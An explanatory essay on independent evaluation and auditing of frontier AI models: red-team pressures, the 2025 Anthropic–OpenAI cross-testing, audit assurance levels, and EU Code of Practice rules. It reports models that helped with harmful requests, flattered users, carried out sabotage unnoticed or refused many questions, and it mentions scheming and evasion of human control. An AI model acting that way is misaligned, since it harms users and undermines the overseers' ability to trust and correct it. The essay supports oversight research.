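Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun a test, review its design, or check whether the results justify the decision to release the model. Rerunning a test can reveal a scoring error. A design review can reveal that a test of bioweapons skill measures only general knowledge of microbiology, but it can't catch mistakes in how the test was run. An assessor who reads only documents learns how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

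Assessors choose their own methods to make evaluation more robust. METR, a non-profit, uses its own tasks to measure how well models can do AI research by themselves. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

Outside experts supplement the developer's team by filling gaps in its expertise. A biosecurity specialist, for example, may help design a test that the company's engineers could not have designed alone.

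An assessor who only confirms the developer's tests can correct entries in the detection table, but one free to try other methods is more likely to add a column. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. However, the estimate of that distance usually comes from the developer's own tests. If performance is uneven, a model can appear safely below the threshold on those tests and exceed it on a task nobody tried.

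### How an employer can limit a red team

Employees have the best access, but they answer to managers. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding can require expensive changes and cause a missed deadline.

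One red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of testing, their boss hinted that they should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another found a way to pause the sensors that supplied data to a weather prediction system. Managers first thought the team's fake disaster reports might be useful for publicity, but later ordered the team to stop its attacks.

Both people worked for outside firms that tested other companies' systems. Hiring outsiders therefore doesn't remove the pressure to report good news, because outside firms also have bosses and want to keep their clients.

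Employers can also narrow a search without suppressing any findings. An outside expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would produce them. This is grading, although the participants called it red teaming. It would miss a harmful answer that used none of the listed terms. Another interviewee thought red teamers who knew how developers had trained a model tended to look for flaws related to that training, which made them less creative. Internal teams may therefore overlook some failures because of the same knowledge that helps them find others.

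These interviews show how organisations can limit red teams, but not how often they do. Ren and colleagues recruited partly through participants' own contacts, and more than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Many worked on specialised products such as shopping or therapy apps, so the pressures at a frontier developer may differ.

### When two developers tested each other's models

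A rival developer has experienced evaluators and no reason to protect the product it is testing. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Each company switched off some of its models' usual filters so that the other could test the models themselves.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack, when their instructions encouraged cooperation. Every model from either company except OpenAI's o3 also showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's models in turn and found that they refused up to 70% of questions in tests of whether models invent facts, and that they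 resisted attempts to bypass their safety training less well than o3 and o4-mini did.

The exercise is only modest evidence that a second developer finds different failures. OpenAI reports that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched problems it was already working on. Some of Anthropic's tests covered less conventional behavior, such as reporting wrongdoing to outsiders or drifting into spiritual language during a very long conversation. OpenAI valued these tests mainly as further confirmation that its models behaved well in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic reports that it learned about limitations in its own models. To measure how much coverage the exchange added, each company would have had to record what it already knew about its models before seeing the other's results.

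Results depended on the method even within one company. When one of Anthropic's auditing agents worked from prepared scenarios, o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most measures. But when another agent chose its own approach and investigated each model 50 times, o3 was no better than Anthropic's models at refusing harmful requests. A developer may therefore get some different findings by changing its own tools, without involving a rival.

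Anthropic also had less experience with OpenAI's models than OpenAI did. It used software built for its own models, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations. It left out o3-pro, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time, because the software was not compatible with it. In a test of whether models could carry out sabotage unnoticed, Anthropic's models succeeded more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. An outside evaluator can miss a dangerous ability because it doesn't know how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model.

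OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, but Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because they take so much coordination. They think publishing test materials for anyone to use will scale better. Competition is another obstacle. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools the same month the results appeared, over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

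### What falls between these evaluators

Each evaluator can be right about the part they examined while the company as a whole remains unsafe. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting mistake an abstraction error, and describe four ways it can happen:

- An audit covers the best-known product but not a riskier version that the company uses internally or built for one customer.
- The company changes the system after the audit, for example by giving the model a new tool or relaxing a filter.
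- Components that are safe separately become unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat completes them in small steps as an agent.
- The company protects its public service well but leaves the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) easy to steal. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards.

The interviews by Ren and colleagues include a small example of the third kind. Psychologists helped a company build a therapy app that gave users psychological questionnaires. An engineer who tested the app thought the questionnaires were sound on their own, but users often became confused or dissatisfied when an AI gave them. The psychologists knew the questionnaires but were unfamiliar with how generative AI works, so neither their expertise nor a separate test of the model would likely have revealed the problem.

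Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company to catch such failures. The audits would cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft or tampering, and harms that emerge from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. A lead auditor would combine evidence about the company's models, hardware and governance. They also propose grading audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

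| Assurance level | Length and scope | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks on one system | Several versions of the model and a little internal information |
| 2, moderate | Months, on one or more systems and the company's practices | Some of the model's internals, extensive documents and staff interviews |
| 3, high | Several years, with a lead auditor and many subcontractors | Full access to the model's internals and authority to examine any concern |
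| 4, very high | Continuous checks designed to detect deliberate deception by the company | A full understanding of systems, hardware and governance |

Level 1 was the highest level anyone had reached by December 2025. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first examples. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

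The levels describe what auditors do and see, not how likely they are to detect a problem. Measuring that likelihood would require a separate test, such as having auditors investigate models with planted problems. Several people who wrote the proposal also work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if more companies commissioned audits. This is a reason to want evidence that audits find what separate evaluations miss, though it doesn't make the argument about abstraction errors wrong.

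### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed requirements for evaluators. AI companies can choose whether to sign it, but they must meet the AI Act's underlying obligations either way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission web page, calls the code an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance with the Act. The page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

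The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers models that could cause harm on a very large scale. Developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Appendix 3 sets out who should evaluate the models.

Under the Code, evaluation teams must "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge of the systemic risk". Suitable members might have a relevant PhD, three years of relevant work, or experience of designing a widely used evaluation method. The developer must give them adequate time, staff, computing power and information. For most risks and methods, at least 20 business days is an appropriate amount of time. Adequate access may include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with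 the fewest safeguards.

The developer must also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models, and good information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential information they need. The standards for their time and access are the same as for internal teams.

A developer can skip the external evaluation in two situations. One is when it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The think tank interface had similarly recommended external assessment unless a four-week search failed.

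The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and have no known feature that materially increases the risk.

This exemption saves evaluators from repeating work on nearly identical models, but benchmark scores and a list of known differences would not reveal a failure that nobody has thought of. The reference model may not have had an external evaluation either, because a developer can use any model released before the Code's publication as a reference if it knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

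After release, developers must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model, with the same exemption for similarly safe models. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. This gives outsiders another chance to find problems that were missed before release, although many more people are using the model by then.

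### One lead evaluator or many specialists?

The case for a lead evaluator is strongest for interacting failures. Suppose a model can help with a cyberattack only if it also evades human control, and each of two specialists has a 70% chance of noticing and reporting their half of the problem. Both halves will appear in the reports 49% of the time. If no one is assigned to compare the reports, the chance that someone connects the two halves might be 20%, so the developer learns of the full problem about 10% of the time. A lead evaluator with an 80% chance of connecting them would raise this to 39%. Improving both specialists to 90%, without a lead, would raise it to only 16%.

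The lead can't replace the specialists, though. In an invented example, a lead who works alone and has a 40% chance of noticing each half of a problem would find the full problem only 13% of the time. This assumes that each half is visible separately. When it isn't, as with the photograph of spoiled food and the request to serve it, a lead who only reads reports will find nothing. The lead also needs the authority to order a joint test.

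The Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need, because model weights and details of safeguards are valuable to attackers. But this prevents a specialist from seeing how their part of the system affects the others. A lead with broad access could see this, but would be a more attractive target for spies. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on the company's premises.

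Expertise is too scarce for one organisation to cover every risk well. The Forum notes that few people combine deep knowledge of a field with skill in drawing out what a model can do. Governments have trouble hiring such people, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. The UK has shown that governments can overcome this problem. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs praise the British institute for using higher pay, fast hiring and its own recruiters to attract staff from leading developers. They want the EU's AI Office to do the same and to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

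It is less clear which approach costs less. A specialist who tests one risk for a few weeks costs much less than an audit that lasts several years, but separate specialists may each have to build their own test software and learn how the same model works. A lead could arrange for them to share this work, but sharing too much would make their findings less independent, since an error in the shared software would affect everyone's results.

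A single lead is also a single point of failure. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Separate specialists add another protection if they can publish their own findings, because they can then contradict a lead who overlooks or softens them. The Code lets external evaluators keep control of publication, subject to confidentiality agreements.

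The best arrangement is therefore probably a lead who must look for failures that span several fields, working with specialists whose original reports remain available. This resembles the proposed level 3 audits, which nobody has yet shown to be practical. A developer could start smaller by naming one person to compare the specialists' findings and setting aside part of the budget for joint tests.

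The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but it organises external evaluation by individual risk and does not assign any evaluator to cover interactions between risks. The developer must decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and must name the staff who oversee, manage and monitor them. The developer is therefore responsible for any dangerous interaction that the external evaluators do not cover.
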